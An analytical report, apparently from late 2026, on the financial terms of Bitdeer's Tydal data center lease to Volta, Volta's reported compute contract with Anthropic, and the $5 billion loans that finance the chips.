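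The split makes sense because the electricity price is the cost Bitdeer would find hardest to predict over 16 years. If the price rises by $10 per megawatt-hour, Volta's bill at full load goes up by about $12 million a year, and Bitdeer's income stays the same. Bitdeer also has power purchase arrangements in Norway, on which it recorded a gain of $13.0 million in the second quarter. A buyer with a fixed-price contract makes such a gain when market prices go up. It is unclear from the published terms whether Volta would benefit from such a contract or pay the market price.

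The arrangement also gives Bitdeer less reason to save electricity. If Tydal's PUE were 1.2 instead of 1.1, the extra power would cost nearly $5 million a year at Bitdeer's average price, and Volta would apparently have to pay for it. A lease can limit this by setting a maximum PUE, but Bitdeer has published only Tydal's design PUE.

### The rent schedule

Both the rent and the service fee go up by 3% a year, so Volta pays well below the $202 average at first and well above it later. Bitdeer hasn't published the yearly amounts, but they follow from the total. For a rent that grows by 3% a year:

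total over *n* years = first-year rent × (1.03ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.03

Total rent over the 16 years is about 20.16 times the first-year rent. A total of $4.7 billion therefore implies a first-year rent of about $233 million, or $160 per kilowatt per month.

| Years | Yearly rent, first to last | Per kW per month | Total for the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $233 million to $270 million | $160 to $186 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
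| 7 to 10 | $278 million to $304 million | $192 to $209 | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 11 to 16 | $313 million to $363 million | $216 to $250 | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 17 to 24, if Volta extends | $374 million to $460 million | $258 to $317 | $3.3 billion | $8.0 billion |

This reconstruction treats all 121 megawatts as starting on the same day, but the second half is due three months after the first. If Volta pays for only half the capacity during those months, the first year's rent is about $29 million lower. Bitdeer may recover that money at the end of the lease if each half has its own 16-year term.

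In the last row, the same first-year rent and 3% growth produce the $8.0 billion that Bitdeer gives as the value over 24 years. So the rent during the extension probably continues from the earlier rent instead of being reset to the market rate in the 2040s.

At the first-year price, Volta pays about $36,000 a month in rent for a Vera Rubin rack at its maximum power of 227 kilowatts. Even the first-year rent is more than twice what Bitdeer earned from mining with the same grid capacity.

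### The exit after ten years

Volta can end the lease after the tenth year without paying a fee. It has therefore committed to about $2.7 billion of rent, or 57% of the announced $4.7 billion. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark, reached the same figure for the committed rent, according to The Block. Comparisons with other leases that use the full $4.7 billion include six years of rent that Volta has not committed to pay.

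Rent from those six years is worth less at the start of the lease, though, because it comes so much later. At an example discount rate of 8% a year, the full 16 years of rent are worth about $2.5 billion at the start, of which the first ten account for $1.8 billion. At that rate, Volta's commitment covers about 71% of the value.

The exit and the extension give Volta a choice that Bitdeer doesn't appear to have. In year 11 the rent will be about $216 per kilowatt per month. If similar halls rent for less by then, Volta can leave, or threaten to leave unless Bitdeer lowers the rent. If they rent for more, Volta can stay at the agreed price until year 16 and then for another eight years.

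Volta needs some of this flexibility because nobody knows what an AI data center will look like in 2037, and the halls may need another expensive conversion by then. Volta also has a reported customer for only the first six years. Even so, the right to leave without a fee is generous, since a landlord could have asked for a year or two of rent in return.

If Volta leaves, Bitdeer keeps the halls and the grid connection, because its affiliates own the whole campus. It would then need a new tenant for ten-year-old halls, and how hard that would be depends mostly on how scarce power is at the time.

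### Delivery in two halves

Bitdeer is to deliver the capacity in two parts of 60.5 IT megawatts each, the first targeted for 31 December 2026 and the second for 31 March 2027. Delivery means that the halls are ready for the customer's chips, with power and cooling installed and tested. Volta still has to install the computers and get them running, so Anthropic might not have any compute from Tydal immediately after the first delivery.

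If rent begins when a hall is ready, Bitdeer loses nearly $10 million in rent for each month that one half is late. Volta would lose more, because its computers would earn nothing during the delay and it would probably be paying interest on them. Volta would normally want compensation for that, but the published terms don't mention any.

Haris Basit, Bitdeer's strategy chief, said on the company's August earnings call that it chose Volta partly because Volta had moved quickly, had found new ways to raise money and already had a customer (Bitdeer, 2026). He also called the commercial terms "very favorable". A more established tenant might have bargained harder on price, and Bitdeer couldn't easily wait for one because the first halls were due within months.

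An analyst asked on the call why Volta hadn't taken the rest of the campus. Basit replied that Bitdeer had kept the last 47 gross megawatts for its own AI cloud, though it hadn't made a final decision. He said Volta was very interested in expanding the relationship. Jihan Wu, the chief executive, said other customers were also asking about the space, but Bitdeer would fill its sites in Malaysia first.

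Keeping those halls lets Bitdeer profit if the price of compute rises, which it could not do by leasing them at a fixed rent, but it would have to raise the money for the chips. At Volta's reported price, a cloud provider takes in nearly six times Bitdeer's average rent per megawatt, but it has much higher costs.

### What the 90% margin leaves out

Bitdeer expects a net operating income margin of about 90% on the lease. Net operating income is the rent minus the direct costs of the building, which here are operating expenses, property tax and insurance. At that margin, those costs would be about $23 million of the first year's $233 million in rent, leaving $210 million. Palmer estimates an average of $264 million a year over the 16 years.

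The margin excludes depreciation, head-office costs and share-based pay, as Bitdeer acknowledges in its announcement. It is also calculated before interest and income tax. Electricity seems to be left out of both revenue and costs. If Bitdeer counted Volta's reimbursements as revenue and the electricity as a cost, its profit would be the same, but a bill of $51 million a year would lower the average margin to about 77%.

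Leaving out depreciation can make a business look much more profitable than it is, as with Bitdeer's own mining. In the second quarter of 2026, Bitdeer took in $168.4 million from mining for its own account and spent $91.2 million on electricity and other running costs, leaving $77.2 million, a margin of 46%. After subtracting another $79.8 million, presumably nearly all depreciation, it had a small loss.

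The same thing is unlikely to happen at Tydal. Mining machines wear out or become uncompetitive in a few years, whereas buildings and transformers last for decades. Volta also has to buy the computers. If Bitdeer wrote off $500 million of construction over 20 years, the charge would be $25 million a year, or about a tenth of the first year's rent. Cooling equipment and batteries won't last that long, so the real charge could be higher.

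Bitdeer will probably also have to pay interest out of the $210 million. A ten-year loan of $500 million at 8%, repaid in equal yearly amounts, would cost about $75 million a year in interest and principal. In the first year, that would leave $135 million for head-office costs, tax and shareholders. Bitdeer plans to borrow more than Tydal needs and spend the rest on other sites, so its payments could be larger.

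Even then, the lease would be a big improvement. Jones (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens*, reports that the entire company made a gross profit of $10.8 million in the third quarter. Tydal's first-year operating income averages about $52 million a quarter. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Bitdeer's gross profit is after depreciation, but the gap is wide enough to remain after adjusting for that.

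### The remaining construction cost

On 4 August, Bitdeer put the remaining cost of construction at about $500 million, or roughly $4 million for each of Volta's 121 megawatts. Operating income from the lease, before interest and tax, should cover that about four months into the third year. Over the ten years that Volta has committed to, it should total about $2.4 billion, nearly five times the remaining cost. So Bitdeer can do well from the lease even if Volta leaves at the first opportunity, as long as Volta pays until then.

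The full cost of the data center is higher than $4 million per megawatt. Bitdeer's chief financial officer, Michael Potter, said on the Bitdeer call that the company had already put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into the site, partly for mining and partly for the AI conversion. If the earlier spending was $300 million, the total would be $800 million, or about $6.6 million per megawatt. That is still below the $8 million to $12 million that Basit had called typical for a new AI data center, but the saving is much smaller than the $4 million figure suggests.

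When Bitdeer signed the lease, it could no longer recover the money it had spent on the mine, so it was right to compare the rent with only the $500 million it still had to spend. An investor who wants to know whether other mines are worth converting should also count the money already spent on the mine and the mining income Bitdeer gave up while the halls stood empty.

Bitdeer had $496.3 million in cash at the end of June, almost exactly the $500 million it needed for Tydal. By the end of September it had $213.7 million, according to Jones. Some of the difference must have gone into Tydal, but Bitdeer was also building mines and buying equipment elsewhere. If it still had to pay most of the $500 million, its remaining cash would not have been enough to finish the halls.

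### Other miners' leases

Hut 8, the mining company building for Anthropic in Louisiana, has signed a larger lease in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that an unnamed tenant with a high credit rating will pay at least $9.8 billion over 15 years for space at Hut 8's Beacon Point campus. Cipher Mining, another American bitcoin miner, announced a smaller lease in September 2025 to Fluidstack, which is also Hut 8's tenant in Louisiana.

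| Lease | Announced | Length | Value | Average per IT kW per month | Support for the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Texas | Sep 2025 | 10 years | About $3.0 billion for 168 MW | $149 | Google, for $1.4 billion |
| Hut 8, Louisiana | Dec 2025 | 15 years | $7.0 billion for 245 MW | $159 | Google |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point | May 2026 | 15 years | At least $9.8 billion | – | The tenant's own credit rating |
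| Bitdeer, Tydal | Aug 2026 | 16 years, exit after 10 | $4.7 billion for 121 MW | $202 | Letters of credit from banks |

Tydal has the highest price, but averages for longer leases include more yearly increases. Over its first 15 years, Tydal's rent averages $199, 25% more than at Hut 8's Louisiana site. Over its first ten years, it averages $184, 24% more than Cipher's.

Running costs may explain part of that difference. Tenants of American data centers often pay them directly, while Bitdeer has to cover them from the rent. Deducting 10% for those costs lowers Tydal's 15-year average to about $179, which narrows the gap to about 13% if Hut 8 keeps nearly all of its rent.

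Several things could explain the remaining difference in rent. Bitdeer signed later, when Anthropic and its rivals were short of compute, and could promise halls within months. Efficient cooling also means Volta's customer spends less on electricity for the same computing. Some of the extra rent probably compensates Bitdeer for the risk of leasing to Volta, which had existed for only about half a year. Location alone doesn't explain the price, since OneQode is paying over a quarter less per megawatt for Bitzero's site in the same county.

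Beacon Point's price per kilowatt depends on how much of the campus the tenant has leased. The campus is approved for up to 1 gigawatt, but $9.8 billion for all of it would be $54 per kilowatt per month, far too little for an AI data center. At Hut 8's Louisiana price, $9.8 billion would rent about 340 megawatts.

The Beacon Point tenant can extend three times, for five years each, which would bring the total to $25.1 billion. The second 15 years would bring in $15.3 billion, 1.56 times as much as the first, which matches rent growth of 3% a year. The yearly increases at Tydal therefore look ordinary for the industry. Three short extensions give the tenant more chances to leave than one long one, but Bitdeer's tenant can already leave during the base term.

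On the August call, Basit said Volta's lease was the first such deal with credit support from someone other than a chip maker or one of the largest cloud companies. If the banks provide the planned $1.3 billion in support, it will cover almost half of Volta's committed rent. Google's guarantee covers a similar share of Cipher's contract.

In return for that guarantee, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price, for about 5.4% of Cipher. If Cipher's shares rise, part of the gain goes to Google instead of the existing shareholders. Bitdeer issued no shares or warrants as part of its agreement with Volta. The banks will presumably charge fees, but Volta will probably pay them, since the banks are backing its obligations.

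Bitdeer diluted its shareholders in another way, by selling new shares on the market. It raised $457 million from these sales in the second quarter, partly to keep Tydal on schedule, according to Potter. The number of shares grew by more than 15% in the first half of 2026, about three times the percentage stake that Google could acquire in Cipher. Much of the money was for other projects, so the lease accounts for only part of this dilution. But Bitdeer has to finish the building before it collects any rent, and until it could borrow against Volta's rent, it raised some of the money it needed by selling shares.

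## The six-year contract between Volta and Anthropic, August 2026

The customer contract is supposed to pay for everything at Tydal, including the rent owed to Bitdeer, but its text is not public. The claims that Anthropic is the customer and that the contract lasts six years still depend on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Volta's chief executive, Ricard Boada, did not name the client, and Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment, according to The Paypers (2026).

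### Is the customer Anthropic?

Anthropic is almost certainly the customer at Tydal. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because they may not be allowed to confirm it. Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, told Digi.no that he would have liked to name the customer but that the agreement doesn't allow it. A day later Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, called Anthropic the probable customer.

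Bloomberg's record with similar stories is better evidence, because it correctly identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer in two other deals. In May 2026 Akamai announced a seven-year contract with a "leading frontier model provider". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said the provider was Anthropic, which declined to comment. Akamai later named Anthropic in its filings, as Cape Fear Advisors found. In late August Bloomberg named Anthropic as the customer in a $45 billion contract with Nscale, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg*, and Anthropic's prospectus later named Nscale as a supplier.

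As of early December 2026, none of the three companies is known to have confirmed the end customer's name. 24/7 Wall St.'s highlights of Bitdeer's third-quarter results list the lease without an end customer.

The contract's length is a little less certain than the name. Verdict mentions the six years while describing Volta's announcement, before it turns to Bloomberg's report, which could suggest that Volta gave the figure. But StorageReview writes that Volta did not disclose the contract terms, so Verdict probably took the length from Bloomberg too. A different length would change the yearly price. Spread over five years, $10 billion would be 20% more a year than over six, and over seven it would be 14% less.

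It is also unclear whether the $10 billion is a fixed commitment or a maximum that Anthropic reaches only if it takes everything on offer. Volta called the agreement a "partnership" in the title of its press release, which could mean either, and Anthropic has signed both kinds of contract.

### The terms that are not public

The payment schedule is one of the main unknowns. Spread evenly over 72 months, $10 billion is about $139 million a month, but the payments may not be even because Tydal will open in two halves, three months apart. Anthropic's original SpaceX contract reduced the fee for the first two months, while SpaceX was still adding capacity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Volta's contract may do the same, or each half may have its own six-year term.

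Anthropic may also pay part of the price in advance. A $1 billion advance would let Volta borrow $1 billion less, which would save it about $80 million in the first year if the interest rate were 8%. Anthropic has plenty of cash and can probably raise more on better terms than Volta can, so an advance in return for a lower price could suit both companies. But if Volta failed before delivering, Anthropic might have to wait behind the secured lenders to get its money back.

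The minimum commitment determines who loses money if demand for Claude falls. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic carries that risk if it has to pay Volta regardless of use, while Volta and its lenders carry it if Anthropic pays only for what it uses. A high fixed minimum seems likely, because Volta tells investors that long-term contracted revenue will support its projects, and lenders would probably not accept anything else from a borrower with one announced customer.

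Late delivery would be expensive for Volta even without a penalty. If one half of Tydal opened a month late, Volta would wait for about $69 million of payments, roughly seven times the rent that Bitdeer would wait for. Anthropic might have to buy replacement compute at short notice, which has been costly for it before. A penalty clause would move some of that cost to Volta. Volta would then want a matching clause in its lease, because Bitdeer and its contractor control the construction schedule.

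Anthropic could also have a right to leave, as it does with SpaceX. The analyst Nick Patience reported in November that Anthropic may terminate its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another neocloud, because Lambda missed a deadline for a lease. Volta also rents its building, and Bitdeer may end the lease if Volta doesn't arrange the letters of credit in time. If Anthropic has a similar right at Tydal, Volta could also lose its customer over a problem with its landlord.

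Volta will still owe rent after the sixth year, but The Energy Mag found no disclosed customer arrangement for that period, so renewal matters. In year 7, rent and electricity should cost Volta about $227 per kilowatt per month, a fifth of what Anthropic is paying. By then Volta should have repaid most of its equipment loans, so it could cut its price steeply and still cover rent and electricity.

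Volta might not be able to charge even a fifth of the original price for six-year-old chips. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin can produce text at a tenth of the cost of the GB200 systems. That is a best case from a company selling chips, but one more improvement of that size by 2033 would push the price of computing on Vera Rubin below the cost of housing and powering it. Volta would then have to buy new chips, with new loans and probably a new customer contract. A renewal option would help Volta only if Anthropic used it, which Anthropic would do only if the agreed price was no higher than the market price.

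### What Anthropic pays per megawatt and per chip

Tydal's 121 megawatts of IT capacity are the best basis for calculating a price per megawatt. Bitdeer (2026) says all of that capacity will run Nvidia chips for a single lab, so no other customer should be sharing it.

$10 billion ÷ 6 ÷ 121 ≈ $13.8 million per IT megawatt per year

The price per chip is less certain because it depends on the estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 graphics chips. The middle of that range gives:

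$1.67 billion ÷ (42,500 chips × 8,760 hours) ≈ $4.50 per chip-hour

| Unit | Price |
|---|---|
| Whole site, per year | $1.67 billion |
| Gross megawatt, per year | $12.5 million |
| IT megawatt, per year | $13.8 million |
| IT kilowatt, per month | $1,150 |
| Chip-hour, with 40,000 to 45,000 chips | $4.20 to $4.80 |
| Chip-hour, with 35,000 to 53,000 chips | $3.60 to $5.40 |

These prices are correct only if the whole $10 billion is for Tydal. If a fifth of it paid for compute elsewhere, the price at Tydal would be $11 million per IT megawatt per year.

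The cost per chip-hour in the table includes a share of the processors, network, building, power and staff, and is based on Anthropic paying for every hour of the year. If the chips were busy only 60% of the time, each hour of use would cost about $7.50.

Other long contracts for Vera Rubin systems, such as the recent Nscale and Lambda deals, are a better comparison than the hourly prices that cloud companies advertise. Customers who rent by the hour can return a chip at any time, so providers charge extra for the risk that it sits idle, and many of the advertised prices are for older chips. 22V Research (2026) puts the Nscale and Lambda deals at about $16 million per megawatt per year. With as many chips per megawatt as at Tydal, that would be $5.20 per chip-hour.

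The published figures for Nscale support this estimate. Anthropic is to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, or $16.3 million per megawatt per year. If those are IT megawatts, Volta is about 16% cheaper. If they are gross megawatts, Volta's comparable price is $12.5 million, which is 23% lower.

Bloomberg reported the Nscale contract only three weeks after Volta's, so the later date doesn't explain Nscale's higher price. Nscale's systems are expected to go live by late 2027, months after Tydal is due, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. A buyer short of compute should be willing to pay more for earlier delivery, which makes Volta's lower price more surprising.

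Electricity can explain only a little of the difference. Anthropic may be reimbursing Volta for power on top of the $10 billion, as Volta reimburses Bitdeer, but that would raise the price by only about 3%. A large advance payment or a different number of chips per megawatt could explain more. Volta may also have accepted a low price because it needed a first customer that lenders would trust.

### What the price has to cover

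The table compares electricity costs and the average rent over the first six years with payments on an example loan. In the example, Volta borrows $5 billion for equipment at 8% interest and repays it in equal yearly amounts over six years.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of payments | Per IT kW per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to Bitdeer | $251 million | 15% | $173 |
| Electricity | $51 million | 3% | $35 |
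| Equipment loan, with interest (example) | $1,082 million | 65% | $745 |
| Left for staff, repairs, fees, tax and profit | $283 million | 17% | $195 |

The last row depends heavily on the loan, which could make the contract very profitable or barely profitable with the same customer, chips and rent. At 15% interest, the yearly payment would be $1.32 billion, leaving Volta only $44 million for everything else. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded roughly 15% in November, according to Patience, but Volta should be able to borrow more cheaply because its lenders can have a claim on the chips and on Anthropic's payments.

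The equipment's price matters just as much. The money left after rent and power could repay a loan of about $6.3 billion at 8% interest, with nothing left for staff or profit. For 42,500 chips, that limit is about $148,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. If the equipment costs more, Volta would need an advance from Anthropic, or investors and lenders willing to rely on what the chips can earn after the sixth year.

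Volta's price looks affordable for Anthropic if demand holds up. 22V Research describes a scenario in which Anthropic has 7 gigawatts and more than $200 billion of revenue a year, or about $29 million per megawatt. That is roughly twice Volta's price, a multiple close to Anthropic's actual ratio of revenue to compute costs in the second quarter of 2026. The scenario, which is a rough guide to scale rather than a forecast, assumes that Anthropic sells half of its computing to customers and that the price of its output falls by over 40%.

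### Serving users or training models

Bryhni told Digi.no that the American company will supply AI services to Europe and will have many customers in Norway. Tydal Data Center has leased dark fiber in several directions to give customers enough capacity. Dark fiber is cable that the lessee connects to its own equipment, so the lessee can decide how much data to send. This suggests the site will be used to answer users' requests, although an operator also needs good connections to bring in training data and copy finished models between sites.

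Bryhni helped bring the customer to Tydal, so he may know its plans. But he chairs the landlord's company, which won't decide what runs on the chips. He also has a reason to emphasize European and Norwegian users, because a data center that serves Norwegian businesses is easier to defend locally than one that exports all its computing.

If Tydal followed Anthropic's overall pattern of spending, most of its chips would be helping to develop new models. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Research therefore made up about 80% of the combined total.

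Tydal will probably differ from that average. Amazon's and Google's agreements offer Anthropic gigawatts of capacity, which suit its largest training runs better than 121 megawatts in four halls. Tydal could still handle smaller runs and experiments. It could also do the part of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. That work resembles serving users and is easier to divide among sites than a single large calculation.

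Anthropic's customers also need more capacity. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, found that usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits may come from the plans companies bought, but the gap suggests that Anthropic is shorter on capacity than its rivals.

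Being close to European users gives Tydal only a small advantage in speed. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Frankfurt is roughly 1,500 kilometers from Tydal and 6,500 from Virginia, so a signal needs about 15 milliseconds for the round trip to Tydal and 65 to Virginia. Actual cable routes are longer, but the difference would still be well under a tenth of a second. Someone waiting several seconds for Claude to write an answer wouldn't notice it. The difference could matter more for voice conversations, or for software agents that send hundreds of short requests one after another.

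Anthropic can combine different uses at Tydal and change the mix during the six-year contract. Its software for assigning work to different chips and clouds should let it serve European businesses from the site during the day and run research there at night. Serving users will probably be the main use at first, given the shortage and Bryhni's statement, but that could change whenever Anthropic gets a large block of capacity elsewhere.

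### What a Norwegian location means for data protection

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), where most of the EU's single-market rules apply. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied in Norway since July 2018. A German company can therefore send personal data to a server in Tydal as it would to one in France, without the additional safeguards the GDPR requires for transfers outside the EEA.

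This makes compliance simpler for European customers, but the GDPR doesn't generally require personal data to stay in Europe. A European company can use an AI service on American servers if the transfer meets the law's conditions. Tydal's main advantage is that customers would have less to document and would be less affected if a court struck down one of the legal arrangements for sending data to the United States, as the EU's highest court did in 2015 and 2020.

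Even that advantage depends on where Anthropic keeps the data. The chips at Tydal could compute an answer while Anthropic stored the conversation and account details in another country. If its staff in San Francisco could open records stored in Norway, their access could also count as a transfer to the United States. A European customer would need a contractual promise that covers processing, storage and access, and none is known for Tydal.

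An American company also remains subject to American law when it uses computers in Norway. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a provider under their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A foreign court's order does not by itself justify handing over personal data from Europe under the GDPR, so the provider could face conflicting obligations. Encryption would help protect stored data if only the customer held the key, but Claude ordinarily has to process a request in readable form to answer it.

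For a hospital or ministry that mainly wants to avoid American jurisdiction, the provider's nationality matters more than the data center's location. In Europe, Nvidia promotes Vera Rubin systems that customers control themselves, with models from the French company Mistral among the options. A hospital that ran such a model on its own machines would not have to send patient data to an American AI lab. If it used Claude at Tydal, it would still depend on an American company, even though the computing would take place in Norway.

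Other customers may care only about the location, and whether they can use Tydal could depend on the wording of their own rules. A company that requires data to stay in the EEA could use it if Anthropic made the necessary promises. A company whose contracts say "EU" would first have to change them or get its clients to accept Norway.

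## Financing the chips and the building, August to December 2026

When Volta announced its contracts in August, neither Volta nor Bitdeer had all the money it needed for the Tydal project. Volta still had to buy the computers and provide $1.3 billion of security for its rent, and Bitdeer still had to spend about $500 million on the halls. On 15 October, Volta closed $5 billion of loans at a high interest rate. As of early December, Bitdeer is not known to have borrowed anything against the lease.

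### What the computers cost

The terms of Volta's loans are the best public guide to its equipment costs. *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports the terms, citing Bloomberg and the data service PitchBook LCD. Volta sought two six-year loans totaling $5.012 billion, with $3.712 billion for about 36,000 Nvidia graphics chips and $1.3 billion for the letters of credit.

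At 72 chips per rack, 36,000 chips fill 500 racks. These would draw at most 113.5 megawatts, leaving 7.5 of Tydal's 121 IT megawatts for storage and the central network. Volta therefore seems to be reserving enough power to run every rack at its maximum instead of installing more racks. Nvidia's design figures had made 40,000 to 45,000 chips seem likely. With only 36,000, Anthropic's average price works out to $5.30 per chip-hour instead of about $4.50.

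If the loan pays for everything, the computers cost about $103,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. But lenders usually want the borrower to pay part of the cost. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave covered 70% of the cost of its graphics chips. At that ratio, Volta's equipment would cost $5.3 billion, or about $147,000 per chip.

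A cost per megawatt gives a figure in between. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center goes to Nvidia. At that rate, Nvidia would receive about $4.7 billion for Tydal's 133 gross megawatts. Huang's figure is rough and predates the Vera Rubin systems, but a total between $4 billion and $5 billion seems reasonable.

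Volta would then need between several hundred million dollars and well over $1 billion on top of the chip loan. Its $300 million funding round can't cover the upper end of that range. The rest could come from Azora, from an advance by Anthropic or from Dell credit, but none of the companies has disclosed such an arrangement for Tydal.

### How the letters of credit work

In August Bitdeer described the letters of credit as a backstop that affiliates of JPMorgan and a second bank would arrange. That sounds as though the banks would take on the risk that Volta stops paying. But according to 李, the $1.3 billion loan provides cash collateral for the letters, so most of the risk goes to the investors who made the loan:

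1. Investors lend Volta $1.3 billion.
2. Volta leaves that amount with the banks as security.
3. The banks promise to pay Bitdeer, up to the same amount, if Volta doesn't.
4. If Bitdeer makes a valid claim, the banks pay it and take the money from Volta's deposit.
5. Volta still owes the investors the full loan.

The lease's exact conditions for drawing on the letter of credit are not public. Typically, the landlord sends the bank a demand stating that the tenant has missed a payment or otherwise broken the lease. The bank checks only the documents and, if they are in order, pays even if the tenant disputes the debt or has gone bankrupt. Bitdeer would therefore have a claim on a large bank instead of having to recover the money alongside Volta's other creditors.

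This protection is expensive for Volta. The loan's interest rate is 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark, a market rate called SOFR. If the deposit earns about the benchmark rate, Volta pays the 6.5 points out of its own pocket:

$1.3 billion × 6.5% ≈ $85 million a year

That adds more than a third to the first year's rent of $233 million. With it included, Volta pays about $218 per kilowatt per month to house the computers, instead of $160. Bitdeer gets $160 of that, and the lenders get the rest because Volta has no credit history of its own.

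Neither Bitdeer nor Volta is known to have announced that the banks issued the letters. The banks probably have, or will soon, because Volta had the money for the collateral from mid-October. Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta misses certain credit-support milestones, and it still listed the lease in its results on 10 November. The listing doesn't prove that Volta had met every milestone, because Bitdeer hasn't published the milestone dates and could choose to wait before ending the lease.

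Sources differ on what the $1.3 billion is for. *Anthropic也要付10%高息，AI债市怎么了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that the money would pay for the use of the data center. 李's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific and matches the amount of the letters in Bitdeer's announcement. If Volta spent the money on rent, it could not also use it to secure the letters.

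### How the $5 billion loan sold

JPMorgan had begun approaching lenders by 27 August, and Goldman Sachs later joined it. Goldman is probably the unnamed second bank in Bitdeer's announcement. The two banks agreed to underwrite the $1.3 billion loan, meaning they would provide the money themselves if they couldn't find enough investors. They promised only their best efforts to find investors for the chip loan.

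The banks had good reason to treat the two loans differently. The money from the smaller loan, which backs the letters of credit, stays in a bank account and goes back to the lenders if Bitdeer never makes a claim. The larger loan pays for chips, which lose value every year. Underwriting the smaller loan also let Volta meet its obligation to Bitdeer even if the chip loan sold slowly.

In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) saw the high interest rate and a credit-rating provision as signs that lenders were nervous. On 13 October the banks were offering interest of 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark and selling the loans at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar. A lender who pays 97 cents for a dollar of debt earns three cents on top of the interest when the borrower repays.

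Lenders had until the evening of 14 October to commit. CoreWeave's shares fell 15% that day, after one of its founders said it could raise unlimited money from insurers if its debt got better ratings. The banks completed the sale on 15 October, at 6.5 points and 95 cents on the dollar, according to 财联社. The larger discount cost Volta another $100 million to $150 million.

Volta received about $4.76 billion in total and owes $5.01 billion. The $251 million discount is more than four-fifths of what it had raised from Andreessen Horowitz and its other shareholders in the summer. 财联社 puts the lenders' yield above 11%. The prices offered during the sale imply a benchmark rate of about 4.5%, so Volta pays about 11% in interest. With the discount, the lenders' yield should be around 12%.

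This financing is very likely separate from Azora's $5 billion program. Stanciuc noted in August that nobody had said whether the two were the same. The October terms describe two loans that JPMorgan and Goldman sold to investors, while Volta's backers describe Azora's money as equity for projects, probably future ones. Azora could still have put some equity into Tydal, but the loans alone account for all $5.012 billion, so the similar totals are probably a coincidence.

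### What is left for Volta

The repayment schedule is not public. The calculation below assumes that Volta repays the chip loan in six equal yearly payments, at 11% interest, and gets its deposit back at the end.

| Yearly amount | Value | Share of Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from Anthropic | $1,667 million | 100% |
| Average rent, first six years | $251 million | 15% |
| Electricity | $51 million | 3% |
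| Chip loan, with interest | $877 million | 53% |
| Net interest for the letters of credit | $85 million | 5% |
| Left for staff, repairs, tax and investors | $403 million | 24% |

The remainder is larger than in the earlier example, where Volta borrowed $5 billion for equipment at 8%, because the chip loan is smaller, though its interest rate is higher. Whoever paid for the rest of the equipment will want a return from the last row. If the computers cost $5.3 billion, those investors put in about $1.8 billion, and $403 million a year for six years would give them less than 10% a year, even before paying for staff and repairs. Few investors would accept a lower return than the lenders while taking the first losses, so either the equipment costs less than $5.3 billion or the investors expect to make money from the chips after the sixth year.

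The interest rate also floats with the benchmark. If the benchmark rose by one percentage point, the chip loan would cost about $37 million more in its first year, unless Volta has hedged against this. Volta may owe interest before it has any income. If it drew the whole chip loan in October, the interest is about $34 million a month, less whatever the unspent cash earns.

### Why lenders charged so much

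Lenders were giving other neoclouds much better terms when a stronger customer backed the loan. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan in March, backed by its deal with Meta, had an investment-grade rating, meaning that the rating agencies considered default unlikely (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal*, 2026). Its smaller loan in August was backed by a mix of weaker customers, and the banks had to raise the interest rate by a full point or more during the sale (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026). Lambda borrowed far more cheaply two weeks before Volta (Global Data Center Hub, *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, 2026).

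| Borrower, 2026 | Amount | Customers behind the loan | Rating | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 | Benchmark plus 2.25 points |
| CoreWeave, August | $2.6 billion | Several, unrated or below investment grade | Ba2 and BB+ | Benchmark plus 5.5 points |
| Lambda, October | $1.0 billion | Two with investment-grade ratings | Baa1 | 6.78% |
| Volta, October | $5.0 billion | Anthropic (reported) | None | Benchmark plus 6.5 points |
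| CoreWeave, December | $4.3 billion | Meta | Investment grade expected | 7% to 7.5% in early talks |

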